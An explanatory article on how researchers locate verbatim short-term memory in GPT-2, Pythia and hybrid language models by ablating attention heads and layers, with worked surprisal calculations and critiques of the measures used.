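# Locating short-term memory in transformer language models by removing attention heads

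## What do short-term memory, attention head and ablation mean here?

A transformer language model is a neural network that takes a text and gives a probability to every possible next word. Suppose the text is a short story in which Mary writes down a list of nouns, "county, muscle, vapor", goes for a coffee, and then reads the list again. In ordinary English, "muscle" is unlikely to follow "county". But when the list is repeated, a good model gives "muscle" a high probability after "county", so something inside the model must have connected the second "county" with the word that followed the first.

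In *Characterizing Verbatim Short-Term Memory in Neural Language Models*, Armeni, Honey and Linzen (2022) ran tests of this kind on GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, and found that it predicted both the nouns and their order. GPT-2 lost most of this ability when they scrambled attention in every layer at once. Attention is the mechanism that carries information from one word to another, and it consists of many small parallel units called attention heads. Armeni and colleagues proposed disabling chosen heads to find where the short-term memory is. Whether this can work depends a good deal on how one defines "memory" and "disabling".

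### Memory for the input and memory in the weights

Armeni and colleagues define short-term memory as the ability to store recent context and access it during processing. It differs from what the model learned in training, which is stored in its weights, the millions of numbers that training adjusts and that normally stay fixed afterwards. A model that completes the first line of a famous poem may be using its weights alone. It can't recall randomly chosen nouns from a made-up story that way, so they make good test material.

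Short-term memory still depends on the weights, even though the recalled words come from the input. During training, the weights acquire the procedure for looking back and finding those words. A transformer with random weights showed no recall at all on the same test.

Niu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Complementary Roles of Activation and Parametric Memory in Few-Shot Learning*, tested the two kinds of memory separately. They wrote facts about invented words, which no training text could have supplied, and gave four small open models 50 examples at a time. In one condition, the examples stayed in the input and the weights did not change. In another, the researchers trained the weights on the examples for 2 or 20 steps and then removed the examples. All four models recalled every fact in the first condition and no more than 5% of them in the second. The researchers also trained one model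 for 200 steps, and it recalled only 4.67%. A language model's original training runs far longer than this, so the experiment doesn't show that weights are bad at holding exact text in general.

In a third condition, the retrained models had the examples in their input again. Llama-3.2-1B, one of the four models, recalled only 19% of the facts after 20 training steps, down from 100% before retraining. The facts were in the input, so retraining presumably impaired the model's ability to use them. So failed recall is poor evidence that the contents of short-term memory are gone.

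*Learning to Remember* (2026), a survey of memory mechanisms, makes much the same distinction between the vectors that a model caches as it processes a text, which usually serve as short-term or session memory, and edits to the weights, which are closer to long-term memory.

Both kinds can affect a single answer, for instance when a document in the input contradicts a fact from training. Some researchers have tried to sort heads into "context heads" and "memory heads". *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) reports earlier work by Li and colleagues in which heads switched roles after a slight change in the degree of conflict, so a head's label may hold only for the test that produced it. Heads that read the context do influence answers. In experiments from *On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering* (2025), multiplying the strongest attention score on the context by ten, across the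 heads of three layers, moved the model from its memorised answer towards the one in the text.

### Where the comparison with human memory fails

Readers may expect "short-term memory" to mean what it does in psychology. According to the review *Expanded taxonomies of human memory*, human short-term memory lasts about 15 to 20 seconds without rehearsal and holds only a few chunks of information. George Miller estimated seven plus or minus two chunks, and Nelson Cowan later estimated about four. Alan Baddeley and Graham Hitch recast this store as working memory to stress that people actively manipulate its contents while they reason or learn.

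Armeni and colleagues liken the transformer's ability to working memory. The comparison seems fair to me as a description of the behaviour (picking out individual words after a delay), but it is misleading as a description of storage.

[Correction: the last sentence above contains a garbled phrase. It should read: "As a description of the behaviour (picking out individual words after a delay) that seems fair, but as a description of storage it misleads."]

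Each attention head in a transformer computes two vectors, a key and a value, for every earlier token (a word or a piece of a word). These vectors stay available and unchanged while the token is in the context window, so the tenth noun doesn't push out the first. The window is the longest stretch of text the model can take in, which is 1,024 tokens for GPT-2. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) describes it as mainly a passive, read-only buffer.

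However, a model can fail to recall an item even when it is in the context window. *Unable to Forget* (2025) tests a broad range of language models for proactive interference, in which earlier items disrupt recall of later ones. Retrieval accuracy fell log-linearly towards zero as the number of updates to the tracked items grew. Larger models held up better, but a longer context window made no significant difference. Forgetting within the window therefore looks like a failure to select the right item, so locating short-term memory means finding the parts of the model that select and copy items.

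### Inside a transformer

GPT-2 small, the smallest version of GPT-2, is convenient for this search because experiments on it take little compute. In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, Huang (2026) ran a full set of single-head ablations on it, with controls, in about 200 seconds on one Apple processor.

The model has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. It turns each input token into a vector of 768 numbers, which also encodes the token's position, and passes the vector through 12 layers. Each layer has an attention block followed by an MLP (multilayer perceptron, a small feed-forward network). Both compute an update from the vector and add it to the vector. The running total at each position is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel, because it does no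 processing of its own and what one layer adds stays there for later layers unless one of them cancels it.

An MLP works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector at that position by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function and multiplies the result by a second matrix. Only attention moves information between positions, so without any heads the model would have to guess the word after the second "county" from that token and its position alone. The architecture therefore makes some heads necessary for recall, but only experiments can show which ones, and whether any single head is indispensable.

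A head starts from the residual stream vector $x_i$ at each position $i$ and computes a query, a key and a value:

$$q_i = x_i W_Q, \qquad k_i = x_i W_K, \qquad v_i = x_i W_V$$

In GPT-2 small each of these matrices turns 768 numbers into 64. Queries and keys serve for matching, and values carry the content. The head compares the query at the current position $i$ with the key at every position $j$ up to and including $i$, and turns the scores into attention weights with the softmax function, which makes them positive and makes them add up to one:

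$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{64})}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{64})}$$

It then averages the values with these weights, and an output projection $W_O$ turns the resulting 64 numbers back into 768:

$$z_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij} v_j, \qquad \text{output}_i = z_i W_O$$

These formulas follow *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) and leave out bias terms and layer normalization, which rescales the vector before each block.

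In a simplified example, a head at the second "county" compares only three positions. If the scaled scores are 5 for the first "muscle" and 1 for each of the other two, the weights are about 0.96, 0.02 and 0.02. The head's output to the residual stream is then almost entirely the value vector from "muscle", which later layers can turn into a prediction.

Textbooks usually present the heads of a layer as one package: the model lays their results $z^1, \dots, z^{12}$ end to end and multiplies the long vector by one large output matrix. Elhage and colleagues point out that this is the same as a sum. Cut the large matrix into 12 bands of 64 rows, and each head's 64 numbers meet only their own band:

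$$[z^1, z^2, \dots, z^{12}]\, W_O = z^1 W_O^1 + z^2 W_O^2 + \dots + z^{12} W_O^{12}$$

The heads in a layer work in parallel and don't use one another's outputs, so an experimenter can remove one head's term from the sum without changing the other eleven. The next block takes in the altered sum, so its output and everything computed after it may change.

At the end of the network, a matrix turns the residual stream into logits, one raw score for each token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the logits into probabilities. The final vector is a sum of contributions, so each logit is too. Ferrando and colleagues show how to calculate what a given head adds directly to the logit of a word such as "muscle". The calculation leaves out the head's effect through later layers.

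### Ablation, and three claims it might support

Ablation means disabling a component, or replacing its output, and running the model again on the same text. If the model can no longer do something, that is evidence that the component contributed to it. Ferrando and colleagues prefer the word "intervention" because the experimenter always replaces the output with something, whether zeros, an average or the output from a different text.

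Ablation is more work than checking the attention weights to see which heads point back to the first list, but Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, review the reasons for not trusting the weights. Very different attention patterns can produce the same prediction, and removing the tokens with the most attention often changes little. They credit Paul Michel and colleagues with introducing systematic head ablation in 2019 and finding that models can do without most of their heads with little loss of performance.

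GPT-2 small has 12 heads in each of its 12 layers, 144 in all. Researchers label them by layer and head, counting from zero, so L4H11 is the twelfth head of the fifth layer. Testing each head alone takes 144 ablations, but testing every group of five would take about 481 million, so experimenters need a way to choose which groups to try.

The results can support claims of quite different kinds:

- A head is necessary for recall if ablating it, with everything else left alone, breaks recall.
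- A head is sufficient if restoring its normal output brings recall back in a run where recall had failed.
- A head is specific to recall if ablating it harms recall more than other abilities, by a margin that ablating other heads doesn't produce.

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) stresses that a component can easily be necessary without being sufficient, or the reverse. For example, one head might mark each token with the token before it, and a later head might use those marks to find the word after the first "county" and copy it (induction heads work roughly like this). Ablating either head breaks recall, so both are necessary. To test sufficiency, researchers can run the model on a story with a different first list and paste in one head's saved output from the original story. The later head's output restores "muscle", but the earlier head's doesn't,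 because the word to copy is no longer in the story. The later head therefore counts as sufficient, even though its saved output already depends on what the earlier head did.

The pattern is the opposite when two heads each copy the word in parallel. Either head is sufficient, so the model can still recall the word if one is removed, and neither looks necessary.

Showing that a head is specific to one task requires a separate test. Huang ablated each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads in turn on a task of copying the last word of a four-word sequence, picked the five with the largest effects, and measured them again on fresh examples. Ablating one of the five lowered the log-probability of the right word by an average of 0.412 nats, which cuts the probability by roughly a third. The average for randomly chosen heads was 0.029 nats, so these five clearly matter for copying. But ablating them also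 hurt the model's predictions on simple addition, and the damage to copying was only 0.139 nats greater, a margin that about 8% of random sets of heads matched. In a larger rerun, the margin shrank to 0.056 nats, and about 27% of random sets matched it. Four of the five heads are in the first two layers, where damage could easily spread to any task. In DistilGPT2, a smaller related model with six layers, the selected heads passed the same test of specificity.

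## How is recall of exact earlier words measured?

Before removing any heads, a researcher needs to measure how well the intact model recalls earlier words. Armeni and colleagues did this with short stories like the one about Mary and her list, which they call vignettes. A psychologist could simply show people the words, but a language model only continues text, so the story serves to make a second list a plausible continuation.

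The researchers drew 23 lists of ten nouns at random from a standard word pool (one begins "patience, notion, movie, women"). They rotated each list so that every noun appeared in every position, which produced 230 lists. This keeps an unusually rare noun from distorting the result for a single position. They also made lists of related nouns, such as birds or tools. Unless noted, the results below are for the random lists.

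The second list is either an exact repeat of the first, the same nouns in a new order, or a list of new nouns. The new nouns are a control, since a model might predict any noun better late in the story because it has more preceding text to use. Comparing the repeated list with the reordered one shows whether the model recalls the order of the nouns or only the nouns themselves.

### Repeat surprisal

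The basic quantity is surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the word that occurred:

$$s(w_t) = -\log_2 P(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1})$$

A word with a probability of one half has a surprisal of 1 bit, and a word with a probability of 1 in 4,096 has 12 bits. If the model splits a noun into several tokens ("sparrow" might become "sp" and "arrow"), Armeni and colleagues add up the surprisals of the pieces. They then divide the mean surprisal on the second list, $\bar{s}(L_2)$, by the mean on the first, $\bar{s}(L_1)$:

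$$\text{repeat surprisal} = \frac{\bar{s}(L_2)}{\bar{s}(L_1)} \times 100$$

Both averages leave out the first noun of the list, where the model has no preceding noun as a cue. A value of 100% means the first list did not help the model predict the second, and a value near zero means the model predicted the second list with almost complete certainty.

For lists of ten nouns, GPT-2's median repeat surprisal was 2% when the list came back unchanged, 58% when the same nouns came back in a new order, and 96% when the nouns were new. Suppose, for illustration, that a noun in the first list has an average surprisal of 12 bits. Then 2% is 0.24 bits, or a probability of about 85% for the right noun. The 58% is about 7 bits, or 1 chance in 125, and the 96% is 11.5 bits, or about 1 in 2,900.

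Armeni and colleagues also trained a 12-layer transformer with GPT-2's architecture on Wikitext-103, a much smaller collection of Wikipedia articles. Its figures were 88%, 92% and 99%. The model showed some recall, and the order made some difference, but the effect was tiny compared with GPT-2's. Assuming the same 12 bits for the first list, having seen the list before makes a noun about 2.7 times as likely for this model and about 3,500 times as likely for GPT-2. Changes such as replacing Mary with John or a colon with a comma weakened the Wikitext-103 model's recall but did not affect GPT-2's.

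The explanation is probably the amount of training text, which was 40 gigabytes for GPT-2 and 40 million tokens for the other model, although the two also differ in vocabulary and in the kind of training text.

Sensitivity to word order also depended on model size. A three-layer model trained on Wikitext-103 had a repeat surprisal of 85% whether or not the order changed, so it recalled something about the nouns but nothing about their order. Sensitivity to order appeared gradually in the models with 6 and 12 layers. Establishing verbatim recall therefore requires both a repeat surprisal below 100% and a difference in repeat surprisal between the original order and the new one.

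### What a new order should cost

A short calculation rules out the possibility that GPT-2's 58% comes from recalling the nouns but not their order.

Imagine a reader who knows exactly which ten nouns will recur but has no idea of the order. After the first noun, nine remain, so the reader gives each a probability of 1/9 and the next noun has a surprisal of $\log_2 9$ bits. The one after that has $\log_2 8$ bits, and so on down to the last noun, which is certain. The average over the nine nouns is

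$$\frac{\log_2 9 + \log_2 8 + \dots + \log_2 1}{9} = \frac{\log_2(9!)}{9} \approx 2.05 \text{ bits}$$

If the first list averages 12 bits of surprisal per noun, this reader's repeat surprisal is about 17%, far below GPT-2's 58%. The two percentages would match only if nouns in the first list averaged about 3.5 bits each, equivalent to a choice among about a dozen equally likely words, which isn't credible for random nouns.

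GPT-2 does much worse than this reader largely because it recalls the order of the first list. After "county" it puts most of its probability on "muscle", which came next in that list but usually doesn't in a reordered one. If it gave 90% to the old next word and split the other 10% equally among the eight remaining candidates, each of those would get 1.25%, a surprisal of 6.3 bits, or 53% of the first list's 12 bits. This is close to the observed figure, although other mixtures of good and bad recall could also produce it.

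So the ratio for reordered lists depends on two things that pull in opposite directions. Recalling the nouns lowers it, and recalling their order raises it. Suppose an ablation destroyed memory for order and left memory for the nouns intact. The ratio for unchanged lists would rise from 2% and the ratio for reordered lists would *fall* from 58%, until both were at about 17%. When Armeni and colleagues scrambled GPT-2's attention, the two ratios did become equal, but at a much higher level. (Other researchers test order by lag, meaning how far the predicted word stood from the current one in the original list.)

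### Longer lists and longer delays

GPT-2 recalled unchanged lists about equally well whether they had three, five, seven or ten nouns, whereas people recall less from a longer list. Repeat surprisal did rise with length for reordered lists, but some of that rise is inevitable. Even the imaginary reader with a perfect memory for the nouns would have an average surprisal of 0.5 bits with three nouns, 1.15 with five, 1.58 with seven and 2.05 with ten.

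GPT-2's recall also hardly changed when Armeni and colleagues lengthened the story between the lists from 26 tokens to 99, 194 and 435. This is evidence against a crude rule such as "any noun from the last 20 tokens is likely to come back". The Wikitext-103 model got slightly worse with longer lists and longer stories. Even the longest story fits easily into GPT-2's context window, so these results are little evidence about recall in long documents, which researchers measure with needle-in-a-haystack tests (a search for one planted item in a long text).

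One result is harder to interpret. When the researchers shuffled the words of the longest story, GPT-2's surprisal on reordered lists of random nouns rose by 8%. They concluded that GPT-2 uses the story's coherence as a cue for retrieving the order of the nouns. But if GPT-2 had lost the order and still recalled the nouns, its surprisal on reordered lists should have fallen, because it would no longer favour the noun that originally came next. The increase could equally come from weaker recall of the nouns themselves, or from a stronger tendency to reproduce the original order.

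### Exact words and gist

Armeni and colleagues ran the same stories through an LSTM (long short-term memory network), an older kind of language model. It stores a fixed number of values that it updates at each word, instead of a separate vector for every earlier token. The LSTM had 182 million parameters, more than either 12-layer transformer, and predicted Wikipedia text about as well as the Wikitext-103 transformer did.

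With 26 tokens between the lists, the LSTM had no measurable recall of random nouns. For related nouns, its surprisal fell by about 5%, whether the list was repeated in the same order or a different one, and the drop occurred only near the start of the list. If the first list consisted of birds, the LSTM in effect predicted more birds. With four tokens between the lists, surprisal fell by 5% for random lists of three nouns and by 4% for random lists of five. For related nouns, the reduction ranged from 12% with three nouns to 5% with ten.

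The researchers call this a semantic gist. The term comes from psychology. *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models* (2025) explains that verbatim traces preserve the surface details of an experience, while gist traces preserve its meaning. People who study the list "thread, pin, eye, sewing" often recall "needle", which was not on it.

The Wikitext-103 transformer is a fairer comparison for the LSTM than GPT-2, which was trained on far more text. This comparison shows a smaller contrast (88% against roughly 100% on random nouns), but only the transformer was sensitive to order. The design also doesn't fully separate memory for exact words from memory for their category. For lists of related nouns, the new nouns in the control always came from a different category, such as tools instead of birds. A control list of ten new birds would have been a better test of whether a model recalls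 "sparrow" or only that the list contained birds.

Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*, came close to running that test. Hybrid models combine attention with a fixed-size recurrent state, which plays a role similar to the LSTM's running set of numbers. The researchers ran a text through two such models, Qwen3.5-4B and Falcon-H1-3B, and then discarded either the stored attention vectors or the recurrent state. The models kept 64 to 98% of their accuracy at looking up items in a list or a small dictionary when they had only the attention vectors, but scored zero when they had only the recurrent state.

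The researchers then gave the models a list with "bed", "rest", "pillow" and "dream" in it and asked whether "sleep" was there. The models correctly answered no when they used only attention, but when they used only the recurrent state, they answered yes far more often than for unrelated absent words. They also tended to say that "sunlight" was in a list with "sunflower" and "moonlight". This looks a lot like the LSTM's memory for gist, although these models also have attention.

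Discarding half of a model's memory puts it in a state that never occurred in training, and Afendulev and colleagues acknowledge that this could explain part of the collapse. They therefore combined the attention vectors from one text with the recurrent state from another. In at least 99% of cases, the answer's value came from the text that supplied the attention vectors, and its language came from the text that supplied the recurrent state. This is much better evidence for the division of labour, though it doesn't test the false memories. Purely recurrent models retain some exact recall on similar tasks, so the zero probably results from how hybrids divide the work rather than from a limit of recurrence itself.

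### When recall appears during training

In *Transformer verbatim in-context retrieval across time and scale*, Armeni, Pranjić and Pollak (2024) studied when transformers learn this kind of recall during training. They used Pythia, a family of models with public copies of the weights from many stages of training. They tested eight model sizes, from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, at 18 stages each, on lists of three nouns.

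Recall appeared suddenly, after about 1% of the 300 billion training tokens. It began to improve at about 1 billion tokens and levelled off at about 4 billion in the larger models and about 20 billion in the two smallest. By the end of training, surprisal on the repeated nouns had fallen by about 80% in the two smallest models and by nearly 100% in the others. When the second list contained unrelated nouns, the reduction stayed below 10%.

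Recall also improved from one noun to the next. In the 70-million-parameter model, surprisal fell by 62% for the first noun and by 95% for the third. By the third noun, the text already contains good evidence that the list is repeating. An ablation might affect the start of recall without affecting its continuation, or the reverse, which is a reason to look at each position separately.

These percentages aren't directly comparable with GPT-2's 2%. The Pythia study includes the first noun, and it computes a ratio for each noun before averaging, whereas the GPT-2 study averages the surprisals before taking the ratio. If one noun's surprisal falls from 16 bits to 0.8 and another's from 4 bits to 2, averaging the surprisals first gives 2.8/20, or 14%, while averaging the two ratios, 5% and 50%, gives 27.5%.

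Later work has made the "1%" look more like a property of Pythia's training settings than a general constant. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, studied when models develop induction heads, the heads that look up what followed the current token earlier. The number of training tokens before these heads appear depended on the batch size $B$ (how many text sequences go into each update of the weights) and the context size $C$ (how many tokens each sequence has), but not on the size of the model:

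$$N \approx e^{13.26}\, B^{0.63}\, C^{0.38}$$

With Pythia's 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, the formula gives about 0.8 billion tokens, close to the point where recall begins in the noun lists. With 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens, it gives only about 46 million. Aoyama and colleagues used Pythia models, among others, to establish the formula, so the agreement does not independently confirm it.

The Pythia study also followed only one training run per model size. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined ten runs, each with different random starting weights, for each of five Pythia sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. It tested whether the model's top prediction correctly continued a repeated sequence. This ability appeared abruptly but at very different points in training, earlier on average in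 larger models. All ten runs acquired it at 160 million and 410 million parameters, but some of the smaller models never did. Copying the attention patterns of 16 selected heads from the model just after the jump into the model just before it immediately produced most of the improvement.

This result may be compatible with Aoyama and colleagues' finding that model size made no difference, because the two studies measured different things. Aoyama and colleagues tracked where heads attend, while Baherwani and colleagues counted only a correct top prediction, on a single example. The heads may form at about the same time in models of all sizes, with larger models sooner using them to predict correctly. Aoyama and colleagues point out that accuracy doesn't change when the correct word climbs from last place to second. Surprisal does, so it is the better measure for ablation, where the damage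 may also be partial.

Whether 1 billion tokens is early depends on the comparison. In *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman*, Oh and Linzen (2025) estimate that a child encounters at most 100 million words by age 12. They cite experiments in which language models gave repeated passages a probability near one, while human readers predicted them less accurately and sped up less than would be expected if they remembered the text verbatim. Linzen, who co-authored the GPT-2 study, and Oh now consider the transformer's short-term memory too good for a model of human reading.

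### Why the ratio misleads after ablation

Repeat surprisal works well for comparing intact models because it corrects for differences in how well they predict nouns, but this correction can cause problems after an ablation.

Suppose an ablation damages GPT-2's prediction in general and adds 3 bits to the surprisal of every noun, familiar or not. The assumed surprisal per noun would rise from 12 to 15 bits on the first list and from 0.24 to 3.24 bits on the second. The first presentation would still lower surprisal by 11.76 bits per noun, as before, but repeat surprisal would jump from 2% to 21.6%, which looks like a serious loss of recall.

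The control with new nouns gives no warning, as one can see by adding 3 bits to all three versions of the second list:

| Second list | Bits before | Ratio before | Bits after | Ratio after |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Unchanged | 0.24 | 2% | 3.24 | 21.6% |
| New order | 6.96 | 58% | 9.96 | 66.4% |
| New nouns | 11.52 | 96% | 14.52 | 96.8% |

The ratio for new nouns barely changes, so a reader could easily mistake the table for evidence of a specific loss of memory. The distortion is also larger when recall was better to begin with. For the Wikitext-103 transformer, where recall was weaker, the same 3 bits would only raise the ratio for unchanged lists from 88% to 90.4%.

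Subtracting the two surprisals instead of dividing them solves the problem in this example only because it adds the same number of bits everywhere, which a real ablation may not do. If an ablation divided the odds of every correct noun by eight, the first list's surprisal would again rise to about 15 bits, but that of the repeated nouns would rise only from 0.24 bits to about 1.3. The ratio would be 8.6%, still four times its old value, while the difference would grow to 13.7 bits, as though recall had improved. Papers on ablation should therefore report the surprisal of both lists in bits, before and after ablation, alongside any ratio.

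## What does disabling attention in whole layers show?

Armeni and colleagues tested whether GPT-2's recall depends on attention by randomly permuting the rows of the query and key matrices in all 12 layers and rerunning the noun lists. For lists of ten related nouns, repeat surprisal was 90%, compared with 3% in the intact model, so the permuted model kept only a little information about the nouns. It apparently kept none about their order, since repeat surprisal was the same whether the nouns were repeated in their original order or a new one.

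### What scrambling does to a head

Leaving out the scaling, the score that a head at position $i$ gives to position $j$ is

$$q_i \cdot k_j = x_i \, W_Q W_K^\top \, x_j^\top$$

The product $W_Q W_K^\top$ is a 768 by 768 matrix of learned numbers that determines which features of the current token match which features of an earlier one. Each row of $W_Q$ belongs to one of the 768 entries of the residual stream vector. If the rows are shuffled, the head might apply the weights for entry 12 to entry 500, and its scores no longer reflect the match it learned. This is true even if the rows of $W_K$ are shuffled the same way, because the entries of the residual stream aren't interchangeable.

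However, some software stores these matrices the other way round, with one row for each of the 64 entries of the query or key. In that case, a head works exactly as before if its queries and keys are shuffled identically, but not necessarily if they are shuffled differently. For example, the product of the query (3, 0) and the key (2, 5) is 3×2 + 0×5 = 6. Swapping the entries of both gives 0×5 + 3×2, which is still 6, but swapping only the key's entries gives 3×5 + 0×2 = 15. Armeni and colleagues don't specify the layout or say whether they shuffled queries and keys alike. Since recall collapsed, they can't have combined this layout with identical shuffles.

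The experiment disrupted how each head selected tokens but left the value and output matrices unchanged. Each head still spread its weights over the available tokens and copied their value vectors forward, but from positions that the learned matching would not have picked.

General damage can raise repeat surprisal, but it can't explain a jump from 3% to 90% on its own. If nouns in the first list had 12 bits of surprisal in the intact model, the damage would have to add about 104 bits to every noun to produce that jump. Even a model that spread its probability evenly over all 50,257 tokens would have less than 16 bits of surprisal per token, so recall did fall. Other abilities may have fallen just as far. Armeni and colleagues report only the noun lists for the scrambled model, and a GPT-2 with misdirected attention in 12 layers probably can't make much use of any context.

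The loss of order is also less informative than it sounds, because at 90% there is hardly any recall left for order to influence. The three-layer transformer trained on Wikitext-103 gave a similar result without any scrambling, at 85% for both orders. Because the 90% is for related nouns, part of the remaining recall could be memory for the category.

Armeni and colleagues conclude that attention is necessary for retrieving the nouns and their order. This is surely right, but only attention moves information between positions in a transformer, so disabling it was almost certain to severely impair retrieval. They note that they ablated attention uniformly across layers, so the experiment doesn't show where the memory is located.

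### Models with a second route for information

Hybrid models are a better test of whether recall needs attention. RecurrentGemma-2B, for example, has 18 recurrent layers and 8 attention layers. The recurrent layers also carry information from one token to the next, so the model could in principle recall something without attention.

In *Contextual Sparsity as a Tool for Mechanistic Understanding of Retrieval* (2025), Zani, Michalak and Abreu switched off all the attention heads in this model and gave it a needle-in-a-haystack test. Retrieval failed completely, but the general quality of the model's text suffered only modestly. Keeping 2 of the 10 heads preserved nearly all of the retrieval.

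Michalak and Abreu (2025), in *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval*, extended the test to RecurrentGemma-9B and to Jamba-Mini-1.6, a hybrid with 51 billion parameters. They hid a sentence about eating a sandwich in San Francisco's Dolores Park inside essays of up to 4,096 tokens, then asked the models for the best thing to do in San Francisco. All three models failed without attention. Giving them the text and the question twice, which helps purely recurrent models, made no difference.

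*Exploring Retrieval in Hybrid SSM-Transformers*, Michalak's bachelor's thesis behind that paper, reports that Jamba scores about 3% without attention, not zero. But the scoring gives partial credit for phrases such as "Dolores Park" and "sunny day", which a model might well produce from its weights when asked about San Francisco. The 3% is therefore weak evidence that Jamba remembered any of the text.

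Afendulev and colleagues discarded the stored keys and values only after the model had read the text, so attention could still pass the items on to the recurrent state during reading. They tested nine hybrids with up to 48 billion parameters. Retrieval from the recurrent state alone was 0% in all of them, except that Falcon-H1-34B scored 2% on one of the two tasks.

A score of zero can also come from a bug. Afendulev and colleagues warn that many public implementations silently ignore a restored recurrent state when the question arrives as a single block of several tokens. The model then answers without any context, and the result looks the same as if the recurrent state held nothing. They checked for this by comparing the model's logits under the restored state with its logits under an empty one. For one model, the largest difference was 0.0000 when the question arrived as a single block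 and 12.1 when they fed it in one token at a time.

These results are good evidence that trained hybrids depend on attention for exact recall, though this probably reflects how training divides the work between attention and recurrent layers. Bick, Xing and Gu (2025) found in *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models* that a few heads accounted for the retrieval gap between transformers and purely recurrent models, and that attention layers in pretrained hybrids had taken over part of those heads' role.

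Michalak and Abreu's proposal that attention in hybrids does little besides retrieval is less certain. Without attention, Jamba lost only 6.6 points on GLUE, a set of basic language tests, but about 42 on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, where it was close to guessing. They attribute the difference to MMLU's greater need for retrieval, which is plausible because the prompt contains five worked examples and the possible answers. But "retrieval" in this sense includes almost any use of the context, which is much broader than verbatim recall.

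### Writing and reading

A model can lose an item from its input at two stages, which can be called writing and reading. During writing, the model processes the item and the text after it. Each layer adds information to the residual stream at those positions, and later layers compute their keys and values from the result. During reading, heads at the position of the answer then use those keys and values. *Memory Retrieval in Transformers* (2026) describes attention in similar terms, borrowed from psychology, with keys as an index of memory traces.

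Disabling a layer's attention at every position disrupts both prompt processing and answer generation. To separate the two, Michalak and Abreu altered attention in RecurrentGemma-2B during the first stage, the second, or both. They call the hidden sentence the needle.

| Attention while processing the prompt | Attention while answering | Score |
|---|---|---:|
| Intact | Intact | 50.3% |
| Intact | Everything except the needle | 3.7% |
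| Intact | Only the needle | 85.7% |
| Intact | Only the needle, with equal weights | 3.7% |
| None | Intact | 68.8% |
| None | Only the needle | 17.0% |

The intact model's score is low partly because the model can attend to only the last 2,048 tokens while answering, and half the prompts were longer than that.

Hiding the needle while the model answered almost always prevented retrieval, so the model normally reads from the needle's own tokens. In the few successes, the needle was too far back for the model to attend to while answering, even if it had not been hidden. Michalak infers that information about the needle had reached either the first word of the answer, which the model computes while still processing the prompt, or the stored vectors of other tokens.

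Removing all attention during the prompt did no harm here, and the score even rose to 68.8%. But if the model could then attend only to the needle, the score was 17.0%, against 85.7% with normal processing of the prompt. The model seems to need attention to the surrounding text at one stage or the other. (The 85.7% flatters the model a little, because the researchers had already found the needle for it.)

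The two rows that differ only in the weights on the needle are the most relevant to verbatim recall. The model scored 85.7% with its usual weights, but 3.7% when the same total weight was spread evenly over the needle's tokens. An evenly weighted average of the value vectors contains some information about every word in the sentence but little about which comes next. Michalak noticed that, at the start of the answer, the weights had a large peak on the token the model had to produce. He suspects the peak then moves along the sentence one token at a time, but he didn't test this.

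### At what depth does a model read?

Depth is hard to study in hybrids because their designers decide which layers have attention. *Probing Hybrid Language Models for In-Context Recall* raises this problem with earlier studies of public hybrids, and its experiments vary the placement of attention in purpose-built models with 340 million parameters. Afendulev and colleagues did find that Qwen3.5-4B could no longer retrieve information when they kept the stored keys and values in only the lower half of its attention layers. Discarding the upper half of the recurrent state did not have this effect. They didn't try keeping the keys and values in only the upper half, so the lower half may be necessary as well.

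The most detailed evidence on a pure transformer comes from He, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens*. They gave the 36-layer Qwen3-8B short prompts such as "Orwell is my friend" followed by a question about the friend's name. They used 100 names, nearly all famous, and five kinds of prompt.

To find out which layers suffice for reading the name, they restricted access to it to a window of 8, 10 or 12 consecutive layers:

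1. They ran the prompt up to the first layer of the window and saved the vector at the name's position.
2. They pasted this vector into a run on the same prompt with an unrelated token in place of the name, ran the layers in the window, and saved the vector at the last position of the prompt, where the answer begins.
3. They pasted this second vector into a fresh run without the name and let the remaining layers produce an answer.

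The model never produced the name with windows in its first half. The success rate peaked around layer 20, fell sharply around layer 24 and recovered near the end. With larger windows, the best success rate nearly matched the full model's.

He and colleagues then did the reverse and blocked attention to the name in one window of eight layers at a time. Blocking it in the first half of the layers caused few or no failures. Failures were most frequent when it was blocked in two groups of layers, one just past the middle and one at the end. The researchers conclude that these two groups are necessary and sufficient for copying.

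The late layers are "sufficient" only in a limited sense. The lower layers had already processed the name before the window began, so the late layers can read the name on their own but couldn't replace the layers below them. The researchers also left out one kind of prompt, all two-token names, and any case where the model gave a wrong name or garbled text as soon as the other tokens in the prompt could no longer attend to the name. They counted "Albert" as a success for "Einstein", which is reasonable for a study of whether the model identifies the person but isn't verbatim retrieval. The model could only know Einstein's first name from its weights, and it wouldn't have this kind of help with randomly chosen nouns.

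### What the other tokens contribute

In another experiment, He and colleagues stopped the other tokens in the prompt from attending to the name. The position that produces the answer could still attend to everything, including the name. Almost half the time, the model identified the right person but produced a different form of the name, such as "George" for "Orwell" or "J. R. R. Tolkien" for "Tolkien".

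On two of the five kinds of prompt, the model often failed to identify the person. Asked which of "apple, mouse, Nobel, and flute" was a person's name, it answered "Mouse". On these prompts, the late layers attended much less to the name than before. When the researchers reset that attention to its original level, nearly all the answers identified the right person again. The value vectors at the name therefore still contained the information the model needed, but the late layers attended to them too little.

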